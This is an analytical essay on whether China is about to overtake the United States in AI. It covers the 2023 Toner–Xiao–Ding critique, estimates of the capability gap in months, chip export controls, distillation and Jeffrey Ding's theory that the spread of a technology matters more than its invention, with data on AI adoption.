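# Empirical critiques of the claim that China is about to overtake the United States in AI

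## The race claim, the 2023 reply and the gap between models

The race claim is the argument that the United States must not slow or regulate its AI industry, because China would then overtake it. American executives and officials have made this argument since at least 2021, mostly about large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Some researchers who study Chinese AI reply that the claim is wrong about how good Chinese models are, how widely people in China use them and what rules Chinese firms already work under. Quite a few of those facts have changed since the researchers first replied.

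### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the race claim comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman warned that regulation could slow American industry in a way that meant "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He was asking the senators for regulation that day, so the warning was more of a caveat than an objection. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, went further the same month, saying that America was in a "relatively precarious position" and that "we have to make sure we move fastest on the technology". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." By July 2025 the idea was close to official policy, and the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

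A fair test of these remarks has to spell out their assumptions, which are that rules slow developers down, that Chinese developers don't face the same delay, that the American lead is short enough for the delay to erase it, and that coming second would be a disaster, perhaps a permanent one.

The argument depends heavily on that last step. Helen Toner, one of the claim's critics, explained where it comes from in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A race has a finish line, and people who see one in AI usually have in mind the first system that can improve itself. Each generation would then build a better one, so whoever started first would stay ahead, and a lead of a few weeks could be worth almost any risk. Toner doesn't think this picture is clearly right. She prefers to talk about a competition, in which systems improve and spread gradually and being slightly behind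 is only a slight disadvantage. Nobody can settle that disagreement yet, but even someone who accepts that there is a finish line still has to show that the lead is short and that regulation would slow only one side.

### The 2023 reply

In June 2023 Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* in *Foreign Affairs*. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. She also sat on OpenAI's board, and a few months later was one of the four members who voted to remove Altman. Xiao was a partner at the venture capital firm Leonis Capital. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who had spent years translating Chinese writing on AI into English.

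They argued that Chinese language models trailed American ones by two to three years, perhaps more. Chinese labs made much of their progress by reworking foreign research, and most of them trained on American chips. The labs also faced censorship, detailed rules on generative AI and a weak economy at home. The three doubted that a US law would slow American firms, and argued that China was in no position to surge ahead even if it did.

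One of the argument's premises later failed, so it matters which ones the conclusion needs. If the United States leads by 30 months, the middle of the range, a law that causes a one-time delay of six months for American labs alone still leaves China 24 months behind. With a lead that long, the conclusion holds without the premises about chips and censorship. Even a law that permanently slowed American labs by a tenth would take 25 years to use up the lead, assuming China kept to the old American pace. If the lead is only three months, the permanent slowdown would use it up in two and a half years, and the six-month delay would put China three months ahead.

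China's dependence on foreign work supports the conclusion in a different way. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared China's labs to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. A lab that only follows can catch up with a leader that slows down, but it can't overtake. If the comparison is right, the size of America's lead hardly affects whether China overtakes, though it greatly affects how long America stays ahead. China's domestic constraints are weaker support for the conclusion. They undercut Schmidt's picture of a China that regulates nothing, but heavily burdened firms can still move fast.

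The evidence on the size of the lead was thinner than the article's confident tone suggested. The figure of two to three years was an opinion the three had heard in conversation. They credited it in print to Chinese AI researchers, and Toner later remembered the sources as Chinese investors and other people in China. They could, however, document hype about Chinese models. In the summer of 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3, and Forbes covered it favorably. But extra parameters do little without matching increases in data and computing power. WuDao's count was also inflated because it combined the predictions of a series of models, and the way its developers posed the questions made some of its test results look better.

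Ernie Bot, the search company Baidu's answer to ChatGPT, did no better. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples at the launch, and users who later got access found that the bot struggled with basic math and translation. These cases are evidence about two products, but they can't establish that China lags by two or three years, since another Chinese lab could still be good.

Ding and Xiao's April 2023 survey of 26 Chinese language models found that 17 used chips from Nvidia, the Californian firm that dominates the market, and three used Chinese chips. One of the three was Huawei's PanGu-α, which ran on Huawei's own Ascend processors and seems to have had much less computing power than good practice called for. These findings are the best evidence in the article. They show where China's bottleneck lay, but they don't show that the models were bad, because American labs also trained on Nvidia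 chips.

The article also drew a comparison with the 1950s, when American officials made policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, both of which turned out to be fictional. The comparison fits WuDao, where observers inferred a rival's strength from a number the rival had publicized. It also fits some later scares about Chinese chips, which Toner thinks come from headlines that give a chip's specifications but not how many Huawei can make.

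The Cold War is a good reason to check an alarming estimate, but no reason to expect it to be wrong. The Soviet arsenal was secret, and better intelligence eventually shrank the estimates. Many Chinese models can be downloaded and tested by anyone, and the tests have mostly raised estimates of China's abilities. Americans have also underestimated a rival before. US intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely year for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets exploded one in August 1949.

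### From years to months

Toner, Xiao and Ding had written that China trailed by "years, not months". That estimate held for perhaps a year and a half. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. It scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks (standard sets of tests) from the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was DeepSeek's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, the previous autumn. Toner puts the interval at three months, the smallest she had seen, and says it surprised her. The exact interval is 130 days if counted from o1's preview on 12 September 2024, or 46 days if counted from the full version's release on 5 December.

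In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in September 2025 and published that November, Toner said the old estimate was "clearly not right anymore" and gave a new one of six to 12 months. She also thought it was an overstatement to say R1 showed there was no gap at all. She passed on an explanation from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that reasoning models were new and the first ones needed little computing power, so the first one was always going to be the easiest to copy. OpenAI had previewed its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, and nine months later Toner knew of no Chinese model as good.

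Evidence since then is mixed on Brundage's point. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, finds smaller gaps for two models that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind.

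Toner dropped the estimate but said she still stood behind the article's point, that fear of China racing ahead was no reason to leave American AI unregulated. That's a reasonable position, but with a lead of six to 12 months, it now depends on what the law would do. A duty to test models and report the results that caused a delay of a few weeks wouldn't give China the lead on any of these estimates, but a year-long halt might, unless the slipstream argument holds.

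Kimi K3 made the lead look shorter still. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers "took comfort" in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead until Moonshot unveiled the model that July. The headline went too far, because although K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, Fable 5 had already replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June.

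### Why the estimates disagree

Several groups now measure the capability gap, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests how well models can hack. The research group Epoch AI keeps an index of overall ability and another for cybersecurity.

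| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Toner in 80,000 Hours, September 2025 | Chinese and American reasoning models, by release date | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | about 3 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
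| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and American models | about 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, overall | 93 days |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case. It looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at eight months. CAISI uses a method from school exams, which gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits all the abilities and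 difficulties together, then finds the American model whose ability matches that of the Chinese model. For V4 Pro, the match was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The individual scores show that the other six months come from private tests. On a set of competition math problems, V4 Pro got 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, a private test built by CAISI in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Scores on public tests can be inflated because developers can tune models to them or the questions can leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same split across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of eight to 10 months on private ones and four to six on public ones. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, so it could not have used the results to pick tests that favor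 American models.

The size of the gap also depends on the dates used. For each open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), Raschka counts back from the day the weights came out to the first day that a closed model on public sale had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though the model had not changed. The gap grows by a day every day until the next release, then drops. Moonshot had also been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and counting from that date gives a gap of 52 days.

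A model can rank second in the world and still be two months late if the leaders release something every few weeks. On that first day, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

Raschka and Epoch AI compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is slightly different from comparing countries. The two comparisons are nearly the same because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but a Chinese company may sell a better model than any whose weights it has released, as Moonshot did for those 12 days in the autumn. Among open-weight models, the United States is behind. Raschka's best American entry, Amazon's Ergo, trails the closed frontier by 177 days, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

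Unreleased models, however, could mean that the gap is larger than public scores show. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private, and at least one American lab, Anthropic, has held a model back. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders of critical software, because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, says that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind five months later. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's estimate for the same model is similar, at six to seven months.

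The gap between American and Chinese models that the public can use can reasonably be put at three to eight months, with the low end from public benchmarks and the high end from private ones. The gap between the best models, including unreleased ones, is probably longer, but outsiders can't measure by how much. Both gaps are well short of two years.

### Chips and borrowed progress

Chinese labs closed most of the gap under American export controls, contrary to any expectation that the controls would keep them years behind. Toner distinguishes controls on chipmaking machines from controls on the chips themselves. The most advanced machines come from a single Dutch company, so buyers who can't get them have no other supplier, and Toner thinks the case for controlling them is solid. She sees harder tradeoffs in the chip controls, which began in October 2022. A ban might push Chinese buyers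 toward Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, strengthening the industry it is meant to hold back. Toner said she had seen no good answer to how large that effect is.

The chip controls seem to limit how much computing capacity Chinese companies have. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko adds that publishing the weights lets a company in that position use other people's computers. The German broadcaster DW also links China's turn to open models to the chip controls. Huawei's most impressive chips are weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than they look, because by Toner's account Huawei used a front company to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make a large stock of parts for them. None of this shows how good Chinese models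 would be if their developers had all the chips they wanted, and in that case the models might already have caught up.

A law on American models wouldn't give China any chips. Washington could require safety tests and keep the export controls. The tests would use up a little of the American lead, but the controls would protect it. Some officials who talk about winning have taken the opposite approach. Toner points to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who took winning to mean a larger share of the chip market. By that definition, selling chips to China counts as a victory.

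China may still be relying on American advances, but it no longer has to copy American papers to do so. A lab can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a shortcut known as distillation, and DW reports accusations of intellectual property theft against Chinese firms. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than the best American models. In joint British and American tests, CAISI gave K3 32% on a benchmark of building working attacks. Mythos Preview had scored 57% in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

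The explanation is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with attacks, which would leave fewer such answers to learn from. But GLM-5.3 came out about two months after K3 with much stronger hacking skills than earlier Chinese models, so either the copying improved or Z.ai developed much of the skill itself. The test results don't show which happened, and the slipstream argument depends on it.

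China could copy the best American models completely by stealing their weights. When asked, Toner said the United States was not on track to prevent this. Her best hope was that China would think the gap between the two countries' models too small to make theft worthwhile. If she's right, rushing to build the best model first gives less of an advantage than the race claim assumes, since the other side may have a copy soon afterward. The first country would still have some advantage, because a country short of chips could run the stolen model for fewer users and would get less help from it in building the next one.

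## Ding's theory that spread matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, one of the three critics of 2023, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power doesn't usually go to the country that invents a technology first. In his account, the great powers of the industrial age pulled ahead through diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention. If he is right, a gap of a few months between the best models matters less, and one country could get far more than another out of equally good models.

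The theory covers only general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. These technologies keep improving, most industries use them, and they prompt further inventions in those industries. Electric cars don't qualify. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, Ding said that AI could transform the making of electric cars, but better electric cars do little for AI.

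### How the theory works

The process starts when a general-purpose technology appears, often in several countries around the same time, since no country can monopolize a field as broad as electricity. Firms then spend decades learning how to use it. They need engineers who can adapt it to a brewery or a shipyard, and some countries train many more of these engineers than others. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education and training systems that widen this pool. A country with this infrastructure adopts the technology in more industries, so its productivity grows faster than its rivals' and it becomes the leading economy. It can later turn that wealth into military and diplomatic strength.

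The switch from steam to electricity in factories shows why new technologies take so long to spread. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand along a shaft, so owners could arrange them to suit the work. Every factory needed a new design, and power companies had to build generating stations. The country that had invented the motor had no special advantage in making these changes. Ding told the newsletter ChinaTalk that such changes have often taken four or five decades.

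The older view, which Ding calls the leading-sector theory, holds that power comes from dominating invention in a few new, fast-growing industries. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), the doctoral thesis on which the book is based, compares this theory with Ding's own.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
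| Source of the advantage | Monopoly profits from inventing first | Wider adoption than rivals manage |
| Where growth happens | A few new industries, with some spillover | Most of the economy |
| Who matters most | Leading scientists and inventors | Ordinary engineers |

Some made-up numbers show why breadth matters so much. If an industry that makes up 5% of the economy doubles its productivity, total output rises by 5%. If a general-purpose technology raises productivity by just 10% in industries that make up 80% of the economy, output rises by 8%. A monopolist also collects profits from the rest of the world, as a defender of the leading-sector theory could point out, but only until someone copies the invention. Chinese labs have needed only months to match American models.

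### The historical tests

Ding's first case is Britain in the First Industrial Revolution. In the leading-sector account, Britain pulled ahead because of cotton textiles, which grew very fast. Ding instead credits iron machinery, which spread slowly through the whole economy. France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs, so inventors can't explain Britain's lead. Britain's advantage was a higher average level of technical knowledge among the mechanics who installed and ran the machines, some of whom learned at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.

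In the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led the world in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. The United States still became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to interchangeable manufacturing, which makes parts uniform enough to fit any machine of their type. Mechanical engineers trained at land-grant universities across the country helped the method spread through American industry, from sewing machines to bicycles.

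Japan is the most useful of the three cases because the leading-sector theory's prediction failed there. By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Japan reached about 90% of American productivity, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding points out that Japan was slower to put computers to use, especially in services. Its education ministry tried to control the software curriculum centrally and built up a few elite departments, while American universities set their own courses and also drew on immigrants. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part, and Japan's stock and property markets had crashed at the start of the decade. The case is therefore strong evidence against the leading-sector theory but only moderate evidence for Ding's.

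The Soviet Union fits the same pattern. It had great innovation capacity, the ability to produce advances new to the world, and scored very well on the usual measures, such as research spending and science doctorates. But it had poor diffusion capacity, the ability to adopt advances widely, whoever made them. Ding told ChinaTalk that the CIA had noticed this as early as 1969. The planned economy that launched Sputnik couldn't computerize its industries. Ding calls such a mismatch a diffusion deficit, and he thinks China has one today.

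Ding also tests the theory statistically across a larger group of countries, since a handful of cases can't show that it holds generally. He compares the strength of each country's training in software engineering with how widely it adopted computers. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of reviews in the journal *Asia Policy* by Drezner, Wei and colleagues, the political scientist Daniel Drezner considers the book's quantitative evidence to be support for its thesis.

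However, the study covers only the step from skills to adoption. The theory still relies on the historical cases for the step from adoption to national power. A correlation between software training and computer use could also arise because countries with many computers need more software engineers and pay to train them.

### What the reviewers objected to

Drezner finds the history persuasive but doubts that it helps anyone now. People recognize a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, he argues, so a government can't know which one to prepare for. Ding replies that researchers have found early signs of such technologies. One method counts the technical fields whose patents use a technology's vocabulary. Another measures the range of fields that cite a technology's patents, which is wider for machine learning than for biotechnology.

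That answer works well for AI, which people in many industries already use, but less well for the theory as a whole. The usual list of general-purpose technologies is the steam engine, electricity and the computer. But Ding's British case depends mainly on iron machinery and his American case on interchangeable parts, so someone relying on the usual list in 1880 would have watched the wrong technology.

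Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. Adoption creates losers, who may resist it, and if the benefits take decades to arrive, few politicians will pay for them. Ding largely concedes the point about losers. He adds that diffusion is hard to sell because its benefits are spread thinly over many people, while the winners from a policy for one favored industry are few and easy to organize. On the delay in benefits, he cites the training programs in the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as a long-term investment that politicians did approve, though he says it depends on their carrying it out in full. He also thinks governments can at least avoid harming themselves through policies such as turning away the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

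Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, object that Ding doesn't say in advance which institutions will work. He finds a country that adopted a technology widely, looks for whatever trained its engineers, and calls that skill infrastructure. Ding admits that he gives no blueprint. He says the institutions have changed from night lectures to computer science degrees but still widen and standardize engineering knowledge. This is a weakness, because a theory that identifies good institutions by their results can explain any outcome. Researchers could avoid the problem by counting the engineers first and seeing later who adopts the technology. That is still possible for AI, and Ding has committed himself in the book to the prediction that the United States is better placed than China to build the skills AI needs.

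David Kang objects that Japan, with far fewer people than the United States, could have matched the American economy only by producing much more per person. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of the American output per person. Ding answers that population is the wrong measure, since a great power needs an economy that is both large and efficient. He adds that Japan came closer to matching the United States than China has. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. China's total output is now about 65% of America's.

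The two figures for Japan, 71% of America's total output and 85% of its output per person, can't come from the same method. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so 85% of the output per person would make its economy about 42% as large. The 71% probably uses the exchange rate of the mid-1990s, when the yen was extremely strong, and the 85% probably corrects for differences in prices. With the same correction, China's economy is already larger than America's. So Kang has the stronger argument about size, and Japan was never close to overtaking the United States in total output. But the theory is about efficiency, and Ding is right that Japan got much closer to the United States on that measure than China has.

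Kang also notes that Ding's own book attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising efficiency, which suggests that China is good at adopting technology. Ding's reply doesn't address this. In the ChinaTalk interview, he credited China's growth mostly to a young, low-wage workforce and the move from farms to cities. The two accounts are compatible, because a farmhand who takes a factory job raises measured efficiency without anyone adopting a new technology. But a country can move its workforce off farms only once, so the figure is a poor guide to how well China will spread AI.

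### A sprint or a marathon

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unlike earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. This is the most fundamental of their questions, and Ding's reply doesn't answer it. If AI can design better AI and reorganize workplaces, which electricity could not do, the decades of adjustment might shrink to a few years, and the first country to reach some threshold might win before diffusion had time to matter.

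The threshold people usually have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Ding argued in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) that American security officials are training for a sprint to AGI when they should prepare for a "diffusion marathon". Toner similarly doubts that there is a finish line. When The New Bazaar asked about self-improving AI, Ding called the worry reasonable but expected commercial use to be "a little messier than that". Companies would still have to reorganize and would need people to deploy and monitor the systems.

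Ding bases this prediction on past cases, and the objection is that those cases may not apply. The other side's most careful argument is *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), an economic model also published by the research organization RAND. It tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Some forces widen these gaps and others, such as imitation, close them.

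In a version with a single gap *g*, the gap changes each year by (*f* − *c*)*g*, where *f* is the strength of the leader's feedback and *c* is the speed at which the follower catches up. If *f* is 30% and *c* is 40%, the gap shrinks by a tenth each year and a head start hardly matters in the long run. If *f* rises to 50%, the lead becomes permanent, and the gap grows by a tenth each year, doubling about every seven years.

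Sytsma ran the full model thousands of times with widely varying assumptions, and both outcomes occurred. A leader can gain lasting dominance without AI that improves itself, because wide use of its AI can generate data that makes the AI better or profits that pay for more hardware. Both routes depend on diffusion, so a country that invents first but adopts slowly could lose its lead on either. Invention alone is enough only on the self-improvement route, and Sytsma finds that a follower can do little about it once it is under way.

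In the model, AGI replaces human labor perfectly and companies can deploy it reliably. This removes the need for the engineers and managers whose scarcity slows the spread of AI in Ding's theory, so the model can't be used to test whether he is right that they matter. If they do stop mattering, China would benefit in one respect, because America's larger supply of AI engineers, the main reason Ding expects it to win, would lose much of its value.

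AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading labs, so the self-improvement objection is no longer hypothetical. The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, partly to help the government understand and respond to automated AI research. If automation were already turning a small American lead into a runaway one, Chinese models should be falling further behind. Measured in months, they mostly aren't. The overall estimates from Epoch AI and Raschka show no steady widening of the gap since October 2025.

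A steady gap in months is less reassuring than it sounds, because if research goes twice as fast, a model that is three months behind is missing twice as many improvements. The labs would also do this research with their best unreleased models, which the estimates leave out. The record is evidence against a runaway lead so far, but much weaker evidence about the next two years.

Even if the sprint is real, a safety law that set American labs back by less than their whole lead would leave them in front when the compounding began, although with less margin for error. Sytsma also leaves out misuse and loss of control, the dangers that safety laws are meant to reduce, so the model can't show that racing is worth the risk. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a national AI strategy needs resilience and risk management at its core, and that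 a country could lose the sprint and still gain more from AI over time.

Ding's theory is weakest as a guide to military power. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book asks a narrow question about how technology produced economic leadership and doesn't try to explain everything that makes a great power. He studies the economy because wealth is the easiest kind of power to convert into other kinds, but conversion takes time. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces, using the example of electricity. They found that general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed effects on warfare and favor countries with a strong industrial base.

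They contrast this with narrower inventions such as nuclear weapons, but a single AI ability could resemble one of those. Using a model that builds cyberattacks on its own takes a few skilled operators and a supply of chips, but not a reorganized economy. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a good deal, which makes the race claim stronger here than it is for economic growth. The leader can also use those months for defense, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

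## How widely China uses AI

If spreading AI matters more than inventing it, the claim that China will overtake the United States depends on Chinese businesses putting AI to use quickly. Ding thinks they adopt new technology slowly. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), he argues that China's capacity to spread new technology trails far behind its capacity to invent it. He made the same argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), and said that claims about US regulation letting China race ahead "do not hold water".

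### Ding's calculation

The main evidence comes from the Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, ranks countries each year on dozens of indicators. Ding sorted indicators from the 2020 edition into two groups. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion group includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. He averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower average is better.

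| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China ranks two places below the United States on innovation and 20 places below it on diffusion. China ranks 33 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, but the United States also ranks lower on diffusion, so China's deficit relative to the United States' pattern is about 18 places.

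The strength of this evidence depends on how the indicators are sorted into the innovation and diffusion groups. If each group had ten indicators and China ranked 110th on one in the diffusion group, moving that one to the innovation group would cut the difference between China's two average ranks from 33 places to about 18. Some indicators could plausibly go in either group, because a company that works closely with a university may be inventing something or learning to use what others invented. Averaging ranks also ignores how far apart countries' scores are, and countries ranked 20th and 40th on an indicator may be nearly tied.

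Another difficulty is that the two groups of indicators reward different kinds of country. A country of 1.4 billion people needs only three excellent universities and three rich companies to do well on the innovation indicators just mentioned. Diffusion depends on the typical firm or school, and China is still much poorer per person than the United States. Any big middle-income country would probably show a deficit on this measure. The deficit still matters for Ding's argument, which is about the typical firm, but it may be due more to China's income than to any special difficulty with adopting technology. If so, it should shrink as China gets richer.

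### Computers, clouds and engineers

Ding's other evidence is about computing, and most of it is old. China ranked 83rd in the world on a 2017 index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018, over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. The cloud figure is more useful because it covers businesses, and most firms that use AI rent it over the internet. The 2017 index mostly measures household connections and schooling.

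*China's AI Implementation Gap*, a later essay by Ding, explains why cloud computing spread slowly in China. Internet censorship and rules on keeping data in the country cut small businesses off from foreign services, and large state-owned companies were reluctant to let others hold their data. The essay also cites a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had started using data-based prediction to improve their operations.

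Engineers matter most in the theory, so the comparison of universities should be the strongest part of the case. Ding counted the universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. The United States had 159 and China had 29. He set a minimum standard because raw counts of computer science graduates, which favor China, don't measure the quality of their training.

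But publishing at a top conference is a research achievement, and Ding argues that research achievements are a poor guide to diffusion. A college with no such author might still train good engineers for a shipyard. The count also gives a huge university the same weight as a small one. Still, it suggests that advanced AI teaching was concentrated in fewer places in China. That fits a complaint Ding cites from a paper by Baidu and Zhejiang University, that many Chinese universities lacked the computing power and data to give students practical experience.

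China's links between universities and companies are also weak. From 2015 to 2019, university and company researchers in the United States co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as their Chinese counterparts. Xinhua, China's official news agency, listed poor exchange between universities and companies as one of five weaknesses in the country's supply of AI talent.

This evidence supports the claim that Chinese businesses were behind in computing between about 2017 and 2021, but it doesn't cover generative AI, which barely existed as a product then.

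### The Soviet precedent

In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding argues that Americans made the same mistake about the Soviet Union. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on research and development than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. One comparison of countries across nine fields of technology ranked it first at pioneering new technology and last at getting it into general use. Its productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, and the earlier estimates of its strength proved far too high.

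So research statistics can hide a diffusion deficit for decades. But China differs from the Soviet Union, where factory managers had output quotas to meet and little to gain from stopping the line to install new machines. Most Chinese companies have competitors who will take their customers if they fall behind. Ding accepts that China has spread some technologies very well, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, but he regards them as exceptions.

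### People who use AI

China's official figures show generative AI spreading fast among the public. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that more than 700 million people, over half the population, were using it by the end of June 2026. The number comes from the China Internet Network Information Center, the state body that publishes internet statistics. Xinhua's Chinese-language story, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026), describes it as an estimate.

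Microsoft's estimates are much lower. It estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China and 28% in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025. The Chinese center had already reported 515 million users in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft uses data from its own products and adjusts for devices its data doesn't cover, so it probably misses people who use Chinese apps on Chinese phones. The official count can overstate use, because someone who tried a chatbot once or twice can count the same as someone who works with one all day. Neither number is good enough to show which country's public uses AI more.

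How people use AI is better evidence of diffusion than how many have tried it. According to the official report, 76% of Chinese users ask it questions. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) adds that 48% use it for images or video and 38% to process text. People opened general assistants and office tools more than twice as often as a year earlier, so use is becoming more frequent as well as more widespread, and some of it is for work.

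These numbers are all consistent with Ding's argument, because chatbots are a consumer product, like mobile payments, and he never doubted that China could spread consumer products.

### Firms that use AI

Results from business surveys vary widely, mostly because the surveys cover different people and use different questions. In 2024 the software company SAS, which sells AI tools, commissioned a survey of managers who handle AI or data at their organizations. It found that 83% of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. At about that time, the US Census Bureau found that only around 5% of American businesses used AI of any kind.

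Both American figures can be right. The Census Bureau surveys firms of every size, including restaurants and plumbers, and it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. SAS surveyed people whose jobs already involved AI or data, and it counted a single trial in one department as use. By August 2025 the Census figure had risen to almost 10%, still far below 65%.

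The SAS survey's headline finding was that China led the world in using generative AI, but more organizations had fully implemented it in the United States (24%) than in China (19%). Among organizations that used it at all, well over a third of the American ones had fully implemented it, compared with fewer than a quarter of the Chinese ones. Ding would expect this pattern, but the survey is two years old and comes from a single vendor, so it offers only modest support.

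Chinese labs released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023, but Chinese reporting from that year also described shallow use. Ding quotes the technology outlet Leiphone as finding that many industrial companies "do not really use large models". The models did badly on specialized industrial tasks, adapting them cost too much in wages and computing, and buyers had no good way to compare them. Ding points out that shallow use wasn't unique to China. In a six-country survey from spring 2024, 7% of Americans and 1% of Japanese said they used ChatGPT every day.

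Some of those obstacles have surely shrunk. Models in 2026 need less adapting than 2023 models did, and they can write much of the software that connects them to a company's systems. This helps firms in both countries, but it helps most where engineers are scarce, as Ding says they are in China.

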